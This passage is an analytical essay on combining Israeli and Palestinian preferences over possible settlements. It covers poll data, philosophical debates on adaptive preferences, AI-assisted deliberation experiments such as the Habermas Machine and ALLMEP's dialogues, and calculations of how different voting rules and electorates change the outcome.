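| Support a confederation | 59 | 36 |
| See a chance that the war will lead to a breakthrough towards peace | 47 | 32 |
| Believe Hamas committed war crimes in the October 2023 attack | 40 | 9 |

Among Israeli Jews the pattern is reversed. Settlers report more exposure to violence than other Israeli Jews, and only 6 percent of them support the package. But many settlers moved to the West Bank because they wanted Israel to keep it, so violence may not explain their opposition.

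Exhaustion may have led Gazans to accept terms they would once have refused. In PSR's *Public Opinion Poll No (96)* (2025), 72 percent of Gazans said that a family member had died or suffered an injury, and most had fled their homes more than once. But in the same poll, 55 percent of Gazans opposed disarming Hamas even if this was the condition for preventing a return to war. And in July 2024, at the height of the war, PSR and Tel Aviv University found that 66 percent of Gazans thought the aims of the October attack justified the Palestinian casualties, compared with 37 percent of West Bankers. Gazans may have needed to believe then that their losses had a purpose. The share of all Palestinians who thought the aims justified the casualties fell from 48 percent in that survey to 23 percent by 2026.

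Some of the support for compromise also seems to predate the war. The Jerusalem Post reported that 64 percent of Gazans chose two states in October 2025, ten points more than two years earlier, around the time the war began. Violence could explain part of that rise, but not the support of about 54 percent that came before it.

Gazans may also be more hopeful than West Bankers about what an agreement would do. In July 2024, half of Gazans expected a two-state accord to reduce violence and 14 percent expected it to increase violence. Among West Bankers, the figures were 37 and 34 percent. Someone who believes peace would bring safety has an ordinary reason to support it, and fear strengthens that reason but does not make it mistaken.

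Fewer Palestinians now see armed struggle as the most effective route to a state, but this explains the change over time better than the gap between the territories. In PSR's *Public Opinion Poll No (97)* (2026), the share who chose armed struggle fell from 41 to 27 percent in ten months, while the share who chose negotiations rose from 36 to 44 percent. The JMCC survey reported by i24NEWS found a larger shift toward negotiations, from 28 percent in September 2023 to 55.8 percent. The share of West Bankers who thought Hamas had won the war also fell, from 48 to 21 percent between the two PSR polls.

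Displacement may make some terms of the peace package more attractive. The package offers refugees compensation and limited family reunification. A family whose house has been destroyed has more use for compensation than a family in Ramallah, and about two thirds of Gazans are registered refugees, a much higher share than in the West Bank. Nobody seems to have tested whether these terms account for the gap.

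Sampling problems are probably too small to explain away the gap between Gaza and the West Bank in support for the peace package. PSR's interviewers could not enter the areas under Israeli military control, so they looked in shelters for people from Rafah and other inaccessible places. They could not reach the roughly 100,000 people who had left Gaza. If all of those people opposed the package, adding them would lower Gaza's support from 55 to about 52 or 53 percent, still far above the West Bank's.

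Fear of giving an honest answer is harder to rule out. In August 2024 the Israeli army published documents that it said showed Hamas falsifying PSR's results in Gaza, and PSR rejected the accusation. But Hamas would have wanted to exaggerate its own popularity, so such interference would make Gazans look less willing to compromise than they are.

Comparing Gaza with the West Bank can't isolate the effect of violence on preferences, because the two territories also differ in government, economy, refugee population and contact with settlers. A better test would compare Gazans from the same neighbourhood who did and did not lose relatives.

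### The case for correcting preferences

The basic worry is that a person's preferences can adjust to their circumstances without the person choosing to adjust them. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If we count the fox's opinion, we will conclude that keeping grapes from him does him no harm.

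An adaptive preference forms when people stop wanting what they no longer expect to get. One sign of such a preference is that it reverses when the options change. Some opposition to two states may be adaptive. In the 2026 joint poll, 65 percent of Palestinians and 63 percent of Israeli Jews thought two states were no longer feasible, and some of them may have stopped wanting two states for that reason.

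Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, would instead compare what people accept with a list of things everyone needs for a decent life, including bodily safety and a say in politics. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, who lacked reliable clean water but felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them to see it as a problem. She argued that their earlier contentment should not excuse the government from providing water.

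By her standard, a Palestinian who had come to accept life without a vote would still be entitled to one. This is a good reason to exclude certain rights from the count, as an option filter does. But it doesn't show that a Gazan's support for a peace agreement is suspect, because the women in Andhra Pradesh had accepted their deprivation, while someone in a tent who supports the peace package is asking for a way out of theirs.

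The philosopher Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people who seem to accept a bad life have often chosen sensibly among bad options and still want something better. An outsider who calls their preferences distorted can easily miss this.

Harsanyi wanted to leave malicious preferences out of his sum. He also thought we should count people's true preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for making a choice. Few people are in that state of mind the week after a bombing, so the preferences they express then may differ from their true ones.

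Goodin, who proposed giving a vote to everyone a decision might affect, defended a broader version in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). Laundering means leaving some preferences out of a collective decision because of what they are or where they came from. He argued that this can be a way of respecting people, since they often have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't.

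Suppose Noa's brother died in the October 2023 attack. She now wants Israel to annex the West Bank without giving Palestinians equal rights, but she wishes grief had not made her want this. Leaving this preference out of the aggregate would respect her own judgement. But if she endorses her new view and thinks she used to be naive, her judgement gives no reason to leave it out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, took this idea much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. It would also require less agreement to rule something out than to make it happen.

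Extrapolating their wishes is attractive because much of what Israelis and Palestinians believe about each other may be false, and replacing those beliefs with accurate ones could reveal agreement that no poll can find. Because the AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes, the two peoples would not have to fight over whose present values it should adopt. Avoiding such fights was one of Yudkowsky's aims.

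But the condition that people have "grown up farther together" is hard to apply neutrally here, because choosing which upbringing to imagine settles part of the dispute. Israelis and Palestinians who had shared schools and neighbourhoods might come to think of themselves as one people and so prefer one state, while those who had grown up as good neighbours in separate states might prefer to stay separate.

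Another difficulty is that the AI would not act on disagreements that remained after people had learned every relevant fact. If a religious Jew and a Muslim still disagreed about the Temple Mount, the AI would leave in place whatever arrangement existed when it started, which would favour whoever controls the site.

### What a correction would have to know

Any correction for the effects of violence needs a baseline, an estimate of what people would want without it. This is hard to estimate because the conflict is older than almost everyone alive. Joint polls don't provide a neutral baseline either, because the result depends on the date chosen. Two states had majority support among both Palestinians and Israeli Jews in June 2016, but the support of only about a third of each in December 2022. Both polls came before the latest war but after many earlier ones.

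The measured effects don't provide a baseline either. If each point gained by the right-wing vote meant a point lost in support for two states, reversing the largest change in the rocket studies would raise Jewish support for two states from 24 to about 30 percent. Reversing the effect of ten local deaths would raise Palestinian support for negotiations by 2.4 points, for about a month. These studies measure the effect of somewhat more violence on people who already live with a lot of it. The effect of a whole life in the conflict could be far larger, but nobody has a comparison group to estimate it from.

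It is also unclear which preferences to correct. Suppose 100 Gazans vote on the peace package and we can see their reasons.

| How they vote and why | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Yes, and would have without the war | 35 |
| Yes, because the war has worn them down | 20 |
| No, because the war has made them angrier | 15 |
| No, and would have without the war | 30 |

In a hypothetical vote of 100 people, 55 support a settlement package. Fifteen opponents reject it because anger over the war hardened them, and 20 supporters accept it because the war wore them down. Correcting for the anger alone would raise support to 70, correcting for the exhaustion alone would lower it to 35, and correcting for both would give an even split. A real poll would show only the 55, and someone who favours the package would be tempted to correct for the anger but not the exhaustion.

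Violence can also teach people something true. A woman in Sderot who has run to a shelter hundreds of times knows how dangerous living beside Gaza can be. A West Bank farmer who has lost his olive trees to settlers knows how little protection he has. If he now refuses any agreement that leaves those settlers in place, violence has changed his view, but the view may still be well founded. PSR similarly interpreted Palestinians' loss of faith in armed struggle as partly a judgement about what it had achieved.

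How long an effect lasts can sometimes help separate learning from shock. An effect that fades within 90 days looks more like anger or fear than learning, because any facts people had learned would still be true. The rocket studies are harder to interpret. People within range face more danger than people outside it, so their votes may reflect a correct view of their own interests. Removing the effect of the rockets would then remove those interests along with the fear.

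Compromises made under duress need a different response. Courts don't enforce a contract that someone signed at gunpoint, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained through an unlawful threat or use of force. Both rules stop the party that made the threat from profiting from it, and neither requires anyone to guess what the victim would have wanted in a peaceful life.

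Negotiators could provide Gazans with food, shelter and safety before the vote and guarantee that these will continue whatever the result. If a Gazan who supported the agreement before receiving this help still supports it, exhaustion is a much less plausible reason. If she no longer does, she had supported it partly to get relief. Discounting her vote because she has suffered would instead add a political loss to those she has already had.

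### Averaging over time or waiting for calm

Averaging several polls taken over time is one way to limit the influence of any single bombing or military operation on the result, and it does not require knowing anyone's true preferences. If an attack lowers support for negotiations by 2.4 points for one month, a two-year average of monthly polls falls by only 0.1 point.

Averaging polls over time does much less to correct for the effects of constant conditions. A checkpoint that humiliates people every day affects every poll in the series. A long average also counts opinions that people have since abandoned for good reasons, and the opinions of some who have since died. When the six rounds of the joint poll cited here are weighted equally, average support for two states is 43 percent among Palestinians and 36 percent among Israeli Jews, so this average wouldn't produce a double majority either.

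The other possibility is to wait for calm. The 90-day result suggests holding a vote only after three quiet months, though the longer-lasting effect on Israeli voters suggests that three months may not be enough. But anyone who wanted to stop the vote would then only have to carry out another attack. That would be more reliable than trying to change how people vote, as bombings may have done in 1996. Hamas and Islamic Jihad bombings killed about 60 people in Israel in February and March that year, and in May Netanyahu beat Prime Minister Shimon Peres, who had helped negotiate the Oslo accords, by about one percentage point, so even a modest shift in votes could have changed the outcome. Every delay would also harm Gazans far more than Israelis.

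A fixed timetable would avoid some of these problems. Each people could vote twice, six months apart, on dates that no attack could postpone, and the two results would be averaged. An attack just before one vote would then have half its usual effect, if it did not also affect the other. Attackers could still strike before both votes, and what voters had learned or suffered in earlier years would still influence them.

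## Using AI to help the parties find agreement

Correcting preferences from outside means guessing what people would want in better circumstances. An alternative is to let Israelis and Palestinians talk, change their own minds where they see reason to, and approve any agreement themselves. On this view, an AI should act as a mediator that can translate, sort through comments and suggest wording, but it should not work out the settlement.

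People then don't have to trust the AI's judgement about what is best, because they can reject whatever it drafts. Discussion can also produce options that no pollster listed, like the lawn in the example of the three neighbours. People may also be more willing to keep an agreement they helped to write than one based on a formula.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The team named its system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. The sample was 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), and the trials ran in April and May 2023. Small groups discussed policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

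Each member of a group wrote an opinion. One language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using a voting rule and showed the group the top drafts. Members then criticised the leading draft, and the models revised it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that the statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's. Participants' opinions also moved closer together than in discussions without a mediator. The results are encouraging, but the participants were not at war with each other and did not have to live with what they agreed to.

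### Four dialogues during a war

*Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground* (2025) describes how Andrew Konya and colleagues tried a related method with Israelis and Palestinians. From April to July 2024 they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilding organisations. Its members held three separate dialogues and then a joint one.

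| Dialogue | People who took a real part (lower estimate) | People who voted on the resulting statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israeli Jews | 70 | 70 |
| Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza | 28 | 12 |
| Palestinian citizens of Israel | 13 | 9 |
| All three groups together | 138 | 71 |

The numbers are estimates because participants were anonymous and the researchers could not track them between stages. A few people also joined a dialogue meant for another group.

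The separate dialogues were meant to build trust. The first group would have to start without any sign of goodwill from the others, so the organisers asked Israeli Jews, as members of the more powerful side, to go first. Each group listed its values, its hopes and its "red lines", meaning acts it would not commit or would not accept from the other side. The lists matched fairly well. West Bank and Gaza Palestinians said they could not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians.

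Israeli Jews would not accept anyone justifying the October 2023 attack, and the facilitators worried that this red line would stop Palestinians from talking about why the attack happened. They settled on letting participants explain what caused the attack but not claim that it was morally right.

### From comments to collective statements

The dialogues ran on Remesh, an online platform that looks like a group chat. Each person typed an answer to a question, then voted on some of the other answers. After the live session, the organisers left the dialogue open for a few days for people who had missed it.

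Nobody had time to vote on every answer, so a model predicted the missing votes. The complete grid of who agreed with what therefore contained both real votes and predictions.

The researchers used the grid to look for bridging statements, which appeal to people who usually disagree. Their main measure was max-min agreement, a statement's support in the group that supports it least:

a_min(s) = min { a(s, G) : G is one of the groups }

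Here a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s. The next table applies the formula to votes on three invented statements by 50 Israeli Jews, 14 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 7 Palestinian citizens of Israel.

| Statement | Israeli Jews | West Bank and Gaza Palestinians | Palestinian citizens of Israel | Everyone pooled | Max-min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
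| Israel keeps security control for ten years | 98% | 36% | 43% | **80%** | 36% |
| The occupation ends before talks begin | 40% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 40% |
| Both sides open joint trauma centres | 80% | 71% | 71% | 77% | **71%** |

If we pool the votes, security control wins, although nearly two thirds of West Bank and Gaza Palestinians reject it. Max-min agreement, which scores each statement by its support in the least supportive group, selects the trauma centres. This gives every group a partial veto, but it ignores how much support a statement has in the other groups. A statement with 72 percent support in every group would beat one with 71 percent in one group and 100 percent in the other two.

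When a researcher also divides people by age, sex and religiosity, one badly predicted subgroup can sink a good statement. Konya and colleagues therefore added a second measure from Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that attaches corrections to posts. It estimates each vote, counting agreement as 1 and disagreement as −1, from this formula:

predicted vote = μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s

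The first two terms are the general tendency to agree (μ) and person p's own tendency to agree (i_p). The term i_s is the statement's appeal across the divide. The last term multiplies the person's slant by the statement's slant, so it raises the prediction when the two lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways.

The researchers kept statements that came close to a slant of 0 and an appeal of 2. Suppose one statement has a slant of 0.1 and an appeal of 0.8, and another has a slant of 0.9 and an appeal of 1.0. Their distances from the target are √(0.1² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.20 and √(0.9² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.35. With a cut-off of 1.3, only the less slanted statement passes, although the other has more appeal. A statement that passed either measure went on to the next stage.

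Many of the surviving statements repeated each other, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 models to extract the separate ideas and write a short version of each, keeping participants' own words where they could. The researchers had compared instructions in English with instructions in Hebrew or Palestinian Arabic. Native speakers, who did not know which instructions had produced which text, always preferred the text produced by instructions in their own language. Language experts then checked the models' drafts, and representatives of each side reviewed them before the vote.

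In the final vote, participants rated every statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements. The researchers counted only these votes, not the model's predictions, so participants could reject a statement that the model wrongly predicted they would support. But if the model wrongly predicted that a group would dislike a statement, the statement could be dropped before the final vote. This risk is probably greatest for the smallest groups, where the model has the fewest real votes to learn from.

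### Equal power for unequal groups

Israeli Jews cast 50 of the 71 votes on the joint statements, so an ordinary count of rankings would mostly reflect their preferences. Konya and colleagues therefore changed two ranking methods to give each group equal power. Max-min agreement did not need this change because group size does not affect it.

The Dowdall score gives a statement 1 point for each person who ranks it first, half a point for each who ranks it second, a third for each who ranks it third, and so on. In the equal-power version, the researchers averaged a statement's scores within each group, then averaged the three results. Instant-runoff ranking removes the statement with the fewest first places, moves its supporters to their next choice, and repeats. In the equal-power version, the researchers averaged each statement's share of first places across the groups before deciding which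 to remove.

In an invented vote, 70 Israeli Jews, 20 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza and 10 Palestinian citizens of Israel rank three demands.

| Ranking | Israeli Jews | West Bank and Gaza Palestinians | Palestinian citizens of Israel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trauma, fund, rebuilding | 49 | 0 | 3 |
| Fund, trauma, rebuilding | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Fund, rebuilding, trauma | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Rebuilding, fund, trauma | 0 | 14 | 4 |

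The same ballots produce a different winner under each of three counting rules. If we count first places, recognising trauma wins with 52 of the 100 votes. Under equal-power instant runoff, the averaged first-place shares are 37 percent for rebuilding, 33 percent for trauma and 30 percent for the fund, so the fund drops out and rebuilding then beats trauma by 57 to 43. But the fund has the best equal-power Dowdall score, 0.65 against 0.61 for rebuilding and 0.57 for trauma, because everyone ranks it first or second.

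The results also depend on how many groups there are. Konya and colleagues made Palestinian citizens of Israel a third group because they may not fully identify with either Israelis or Palestinians, and a two-way division could have marginalised them. The reason is good, but the choice makes two of the three groups Palestinian, so Israeli Jews have a third of the influence on the averaged scores instead of the half they would have if the two groups were Jews and Palestinians. In the real vote, one Palestinian citizen's ranking had about seven times the weight of one Israeli Jew's.

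### What the peacebuilders agreed on

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region.

| Statement | Instant-runoff rank | Dowdall score | Max-min agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *To world leaders* | | | |
| An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 1 | 0.88 | 92% |
| Recognition of both sides' trauma | 2 | 0.27 | 93% |
| An international fund to prepare for a full solution | 3 | 0.33 | 93% |
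| A place for civil society in peace talks | 4 | 0.29 | 94% |
| A global coalition to rebuild Gaza | 5 | 0.31 | 90% |
| *To people in the region* | | | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 1 | 0.50 | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 2 | 0.49 | 92% |
| Press governments to stop fighting and negotiate | 3 | 0.47 | 84% |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 4 | 0.43 | 96% |
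| Build a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 5 | 0.20 | 92% |

Every statement had at least 84 percent agreement in each group, and every demand to world leaders had at least 90 percent. The ceasefire and hostage release had a Dowdall score of 0.88, which means that at least three quarters of people, on the equal-power average, ranked them first.

The percentages look more precise than they are. Only seven or eight Palestinian citizens of Israel voted, so all of them must have agreed with the nine statements that reached 90 percent, since a single refusal would have put a statement below that. But if only 65 percent of a much larger group agreed with a statement, seven people drawn from it at random would still all agree about one time in twenty, and these voters were not drawn at random.

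The participants were all peacebuilders who had volunteered, and Konya and colleagues say that the results do not represent the two publics. Their paper includes findings from the separate dialogues that helped prepare for the joint one, and joint statements that the participants meant for outsiders. It leaves out votes on the peacebuilders' own strategy and all figures for individual groups, because the researchers feared that someone might use them to stir up division. Leaving them out is understandable in wartime, but it means readers cannot see how many proposals failed.

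ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) provides a little of the missing information. It reports that agreement was generally 60 percent or more across the groups, which suggests that the ten published statements were among the most popular. It also reports that Israeli Jews talked more about repairing relationships and dealing with trauma, while Palestinians talked more about justice, self-determination and ending the occupation. On tactics, it found that 53 percent preferred to put pressure on leaders and 42 percent preferred to build public support first.

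There was no control group either, so the peacebuilders might have agreed on the same ten statements without the AI. The clearest benefit was speed. Konya and colleagues estimate that the models did in a few hours drafting that can take negotiators months. Machine translation also let people take part in Hebrew, Arabic or English. Some participants valued being able to speak anonymously, without fear of judgement. Others found the live sessions too fast, or wanted to see each other's faces.

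### AI Pulse since 2024

ALLMEP has continued the work under the name AI Pulse, which is separate from the *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* polls. In June 2025 it surveyed more than 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders, and their ideas went to eight working groups at a conference in Paris (ALLMEP, *Amidst Regional Escalation, Civil Society Took Center Stage in Paris*). A year later, 150 such leaders took joint proposals to governments before the G7 summit, according to PR Newswire's *G7 Leaders Confront Middle East Crisis with Joint Israeli-Palestinian Proposals in Hand* (2026). Britain, Canada and Australia announced an international fund for Israeli–Palestinian peacebuilding on the same occasion.

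It is unclear how much the dialogues contributed to this. An international fund was one of the five demands from 2024, but ALLMEP had been campaigning for one since 2009, and it recruited the participants through its own member organisations. People who work for peacebuilding groups also have an interest in giving civil society a place in peace talks, the demand with the highest max-min agreement. They may well be right about both demands, but a different network would probably have produced a different list.

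AI Pulse now also covers the general public, mostly through separate polls of Israelis and Palestinians. ALLMEP's *AI Pulse*, the project's own page, still presented cross-border dialogues between ordinary Israelis and Palestinians as an aspiration. The first public studies covered Israelis, and ALLMEP had no comparable Palestinian data in September 2025 but had it by April 2026. ALLMEP's *It's Time 2026* (2026) reports that 74 percent of Israelis would support or accept regional normalization and a Palestinian state, and that 81 percent of Palestinians could accept a regional deal that included such a state.

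Pew Research Center found far lower figures in the same spring, but Pew asked whether two such states could coexist peacefully, while ALLMEP asked what people could live with. ALLMEP asked Americans a version of its question in *Americans perspectives on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict at a crossroads* (2025). Respondents could call a regional deal essential, desirable, acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and only the last answer counted as rejection. The poll found that 51 percent wanted the deal and another 40 percent were "ok with it", which gives a headline figure of 91 percent.

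If ALLMEP used the same scale for Israelis and Palestinians, its figures include everyone who would merely tolerate the deal. Those figures are useful to a mediator. Colin Irwin, a British researcher, used this scale in Northern Ireland in the 1990s to find terms each community could tolerate. But like the joint poll's choice between regional peace and war, the scale doesn't show how people would vote if they could carry on as before.

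### Whether mediation avoids choosing a rule

In practice, a mediator still needs a rule for how to count Israelis and Palestinians, but the rule applies earlier, before people say whether they agree. The Habermas Machine, for example, picks each draft by a vote among simulated voters. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a broader version of this point, made by the researcher Palomo Hernández in 2025, that a system's target, its training data and its way of combining opinions all build in a view of what deliberation is for.

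The peacebuilder dialogues involved most of the same choices as a referendum. ALLMEP's invitations determined who could take part. The organisers decided that there were three groups, wrote the questions and set the cut-off for bridging statements. They chose two topics for publication based on what ALLMEP could use in its advocacy.

Even the choice of score changes the result. Both ranking methods put the ceasefire and hostage release first among the demands to world leaders, but it came fourth of five by max-min agreement, behind a place for civil society in peace talks. Among the messages to the region, self-determination for both peoples came first by max-min agreement and fourth by the other two scores. The rankings measure what people care about most, while max-min agreement measures what the fewest people in any group object to, so a mediator who reports only one of them is deciding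 which of these matters.

Other tools show the range of opinion instead of looking for a single agreed statement. *Habermolt* (2026) compares the Habermas Machine with Polis, which groups people by how they vote and maps where the groups disagree. Generative social choice selects a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support. On Jerusalem, the Habermas Machine might produce a sentence about shared holy places, while a proportional set might contain one demand for Israeli sovereignty, one for Palestinian sovereignty and one for international control. Negotiators would learn more from the set, although it is less comforting.

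The philosopher Volpe objects to the goal of consensus itself. Volpe argues that in Habermas's own theory, people don't hold a discussion in order to reach consensus, and that a system that optimizes for it may undermine their freedom to work out their own views. This matters more in a conflict between unequal sides. A Palestinian who wants to talk about justice might find that the statements most likely to pass are about shared pain instead.

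Konya and colleagues also acknowledge that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on specific ones. None of their ten statements says where a border should run, who would govern the Old City or how many refugees could return. The call to end the occupation is the boldest, and Israeli Jewish peacebuilders took a real political position by supporting it. But even with that statement, one supporter may mean a withdrawal from every settlement, and another may expect land swaps that leave most settlers where they are.

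The screening method also makes a detailed settlement harder to find, because it tests each statement separately. In the 2024 joint poll, a 50 percent cut-off in every group would have removed all eleven terms of the peace package, although some people who disliked individual terms accepted the whole package. A mediator would have to draft and test complete packages. Konya and colleagues suggest something close to this, in which a model combines ideas into balanced proposals, people criticise and revise them, and a human vote decides whether they count as common ground.

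Such a process would be a lot of work for participants, who would have to keep reading, writing and coming back as the drafts changed. Some people would also refuse to let an AI mediate, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that willingness is much lower in certain groups. If the people who stay away are also the most hostile to compromise, a mediated agreement will look more popular than it is. Konya and colleagues propose developing statements online with a varied group, then holding the final vote by telephone and in person with a representative sample, including people in refugee camps and rural areas. This is a sensible remedy, though someone would have to decide which refugees to include.

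Mediation has a large advantage over computing an outcome because mistakes in its rule do less harm. A badly chosen score might hide a promising idea or promote an empty one, but it cannot impose a border on anyone as long as the output remains a proposal. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) treats common ground as what people will accept for the sake of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. Finding common ground can clarify what people still disagree about, but they then have to vote or negotiate. Israelis and Palestinians would then have to settle whether one side's refusal is enough to block an agreement, and the present situation would continue until they did.

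## What different rules select from the same figures

The September 2026 joint poll covers both publics and several possible settlements, so every rule described so far can be applied to its figures. Pooling the answers also requires weights. By the earlier rough estimates, resident adults are about 54 percent Jews and "others", 33 percent Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, and 13 percent Palestinian citizens of Israel. The support figures come from Wattan News Agency.

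In the table, Palestinian citizens count as Israelis for the equal-weight and double-majority rules. "Unknown" means the pollsters did not ask at least one of the groups, or Wattan gives no figure for it. A range shows the lowest and highest possible results.

Own calculation from the September 2026 joint poll, in percent:

| | Pooled approval of residents | Equal weight per people | Max-min, three groups | Double majority | Israeli citizens only | Israeli Jews only | Palestinians of the territories only |
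| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Calculation* | 0.54 × Jews + 0.33 × Palestinians + 0.13 × Palestinian citizens | Average of Israelis and Palestinians | Lowest of the three groups | Over 50 on both sides | 0.81 × Jews + 0.19 × Palestinian citizens | As polled | As polled |
| Two states | 40 | 42 | 24 | Fails | 35 | 24 | 49 |
| Confederation | 31 | 35 | 15 | Fails | 24 | 15 | 45 |
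| Equal single state | Unknown (20–33) | Unknown (24–34) | Unknown (13 at most) | Fails | Unknown (11–30) | 13 | 38 |
| Unequal single state, Israeli-ruled (annexation) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (34–53) | 42 | Unknown |
| Unequal single state, Palestinian-ruled | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fails | Unknown | Unknown | 41 |

### Which settlement comes first

Of the three settlements that the pollsters put to both publics, two states comes first in every column. The missing figure can't change that, because even if every Palestinian citizen of Israel supported an equal single state, that option would reach only 33 percent in the pooled count. Tel Aviv University found that 49 percent of them supported it in 2024.

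The two unequal states are harder to rank because pollsters did not ask the people who would lose their rights under each one whether they supported it. To overtake two states in the pooled count, annexation would need support from about 38 percent of all Palestinians, including citizens of Israel, and a Palestinian-ruled unequal state would need support from about 45 percent of Israeli Jews. Support that high is very unlikely in either case.

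If only Israeli Jews are counted, annexation comes first, 18 points ahead of two states, but the two are very close when all Israeli citizens are counted. Arab citizens are a fifth of the electorate, and 7 percent of them supported annexation in Tel Aviv University's Peace Index of July 2026. If that share also holds for the joint poll's question, annexation and two states each have the support of 35 percent of Israelis.

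The two questions differ, though. The Peace Index option covers all the occupied territories and describes "one state under Israeli rule with limited rights for Palestinians" (Tel Aviv University, 2026), while the joint poll's option covers only the West Bank. In the Peace Index, two states leads annexation by 33 to 28 percent among all Israelis.

Two states comes first, and confederation almost certainly second, whether the formula pools everyone, averages the two peoples or scores each option by its support in the least supportive group. The choice among these formulas therefore matters less than the choice of electorate. Rules that need rankings might give different results, but the joint poll can't be used to test them.

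### The majority threshold

None of the known figures in the table reaches 50 percent, so a rule that requires a majority selects the default. Annexation could win a majority of Israeli citizens only if about 84 percent of Palestinian citizens of Israel supported it.

Support for two states clearly falls short of a majority among Israeli Jews and in the pooled count, where it is 10 points short. The shortfall is uncertain among Palestinians. The Palestinian sample had 1,200 adults and a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Palestinians and the long-term aspirations of the Palestinian Authority and PLO*, so 49 percent is indistinguishable from a narrow majority. The percentage also counts people without an opinion as voting no. Most referendums count only the votes cast, so the 49 percent would be a majority if they all voted and more than 2 percent of Palestinians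 did not.

Regrouping the voters can also produce a Palestinian majority for two states. If Palestinian citizens of Israel were counted with Palestinians in the territories, about 59 percent of the combined group would support two states and about half a confederation. There would still be no double majority, because the other side would then consist only of Jews.

Support for two states among Israeli Jews could change the outcome without reaching 50 percent. It was 43 percent in June 2018. If it returned to that level and nobody else changed their mind, two states would have the support of just over 50 percent of the pooled count and 51 percent of Israeli citizens. The double majority would then depend on one or two percentage points of Palestinian support.

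A worse default could have the same effect. If the regional war described in the 2024 question by PSR and Tel Aviv University had been the default, a regional peace with two states would have had a double majority.

### Adding refugees and diasporas

Because two states is 10 points short of half among 9.6 million resident adults, any voters from abroad would have to make up the difference. The support they would need is

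50 + 10 × (resident adults ÷ added adults).

The next table applies this, assuming that Palestinians abroad have the same share of minors as those in the territories and that Jews abroad have the same share as Israeli Jews.

Own calculation:

| People added to the pooled count | Adults | Support needed for two states to reach 50 percent overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered refugees abroad | 1.9 million | About 100% |
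| All Palestinians abroad | 4.6 million | 71% |
| Jews abroad | 5.7 million | 67% |
| Both diasporas | 10.3 million | 59% |

Adding registered refugees to a pooled count would let a two-state settlement win only if almost all of them supported it. Under a double majority, 52 percent support among them would be enough to lift the Palestinian side above half. The Israeli side would still fall short of half unless Jews abroad also voted and two thirds of them were in favour.

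Diaspora voters could also change which settlement comes first. An equal single state would overtake two states if it led by about 29 points among all Palestinians abroad, for example by 65 to 36 percent, assuming Palestinian citizens of Israel still support it at the 2024 rate. Annexation would need a lead of about 28 points among Jews abroad, assuming it has the support of no Palestinians in the territories and 7 percent of Palestinian citizens of Israel.

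The joint poll covers neither diaspora. In PSR's 2003 survey, 50 percent of refugees in Jordan accepted the Taba proposal and 37 percent rejected it. That level of acceptance is well below the 71 percent that a pooled majority would require, but the survey is too old, and its question too different, to show how these refugees would vote now.

### Changing the list of options

In the same joint poll, two proposals have more support than a two-state solution. One is Trump's twenty-point plan for Gaza, which 49 percent of Palestinians, 41 percent of Israeli Jews and 64 percent of Palestinian citizens of Israel support. The other is a regional peace framework that depends on progress with that plan.

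Own calculation, in percent:

| | Pooled | Equal weight per people | Max-min, three groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's plan | 47 | 47 | 41 |
| Regional peace framework | 44 | 45 | 35 |
| Two states | 40 | 42 | 24 |

Trump's plan would win under all three formulas if it were on the ballot. It probably shouldn't be on the same ballot as two states, a confederation or annexation of the West Bank, because it deals mainly with Gaza and leaves the final settlement open. Someone could support the plan and still want any of those outcomes. But whoever draws up the ballot has to decide whether to include it, and in this case that decision determines the winner.

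Adding the status quo as an option makes less difference. In the July Peace Index, 25 percent of Israeli Jews supported the status quo and 24 percent supported two states, but only 12 percent of Arab citizens supported the status quo. Two states still ranks first by max-min agreement between these two groups, with 24 percent, followed by the status quo with 12 percent.

The list of options matters most under plurality voting, in which each person picks one option and the option with the largest share wins. Three 2026 polls asked people to pick one outcome, and their one-state options can be counted separately or together.

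| Poll | Two states | One-state options counted separately | One-state options merged | Does merging change the winner? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israelis, Geneva Initiative | 28.6 | 24.8 with fewer rights for Palestinians, 6.3 with equal rights | 31.1 | Yes |
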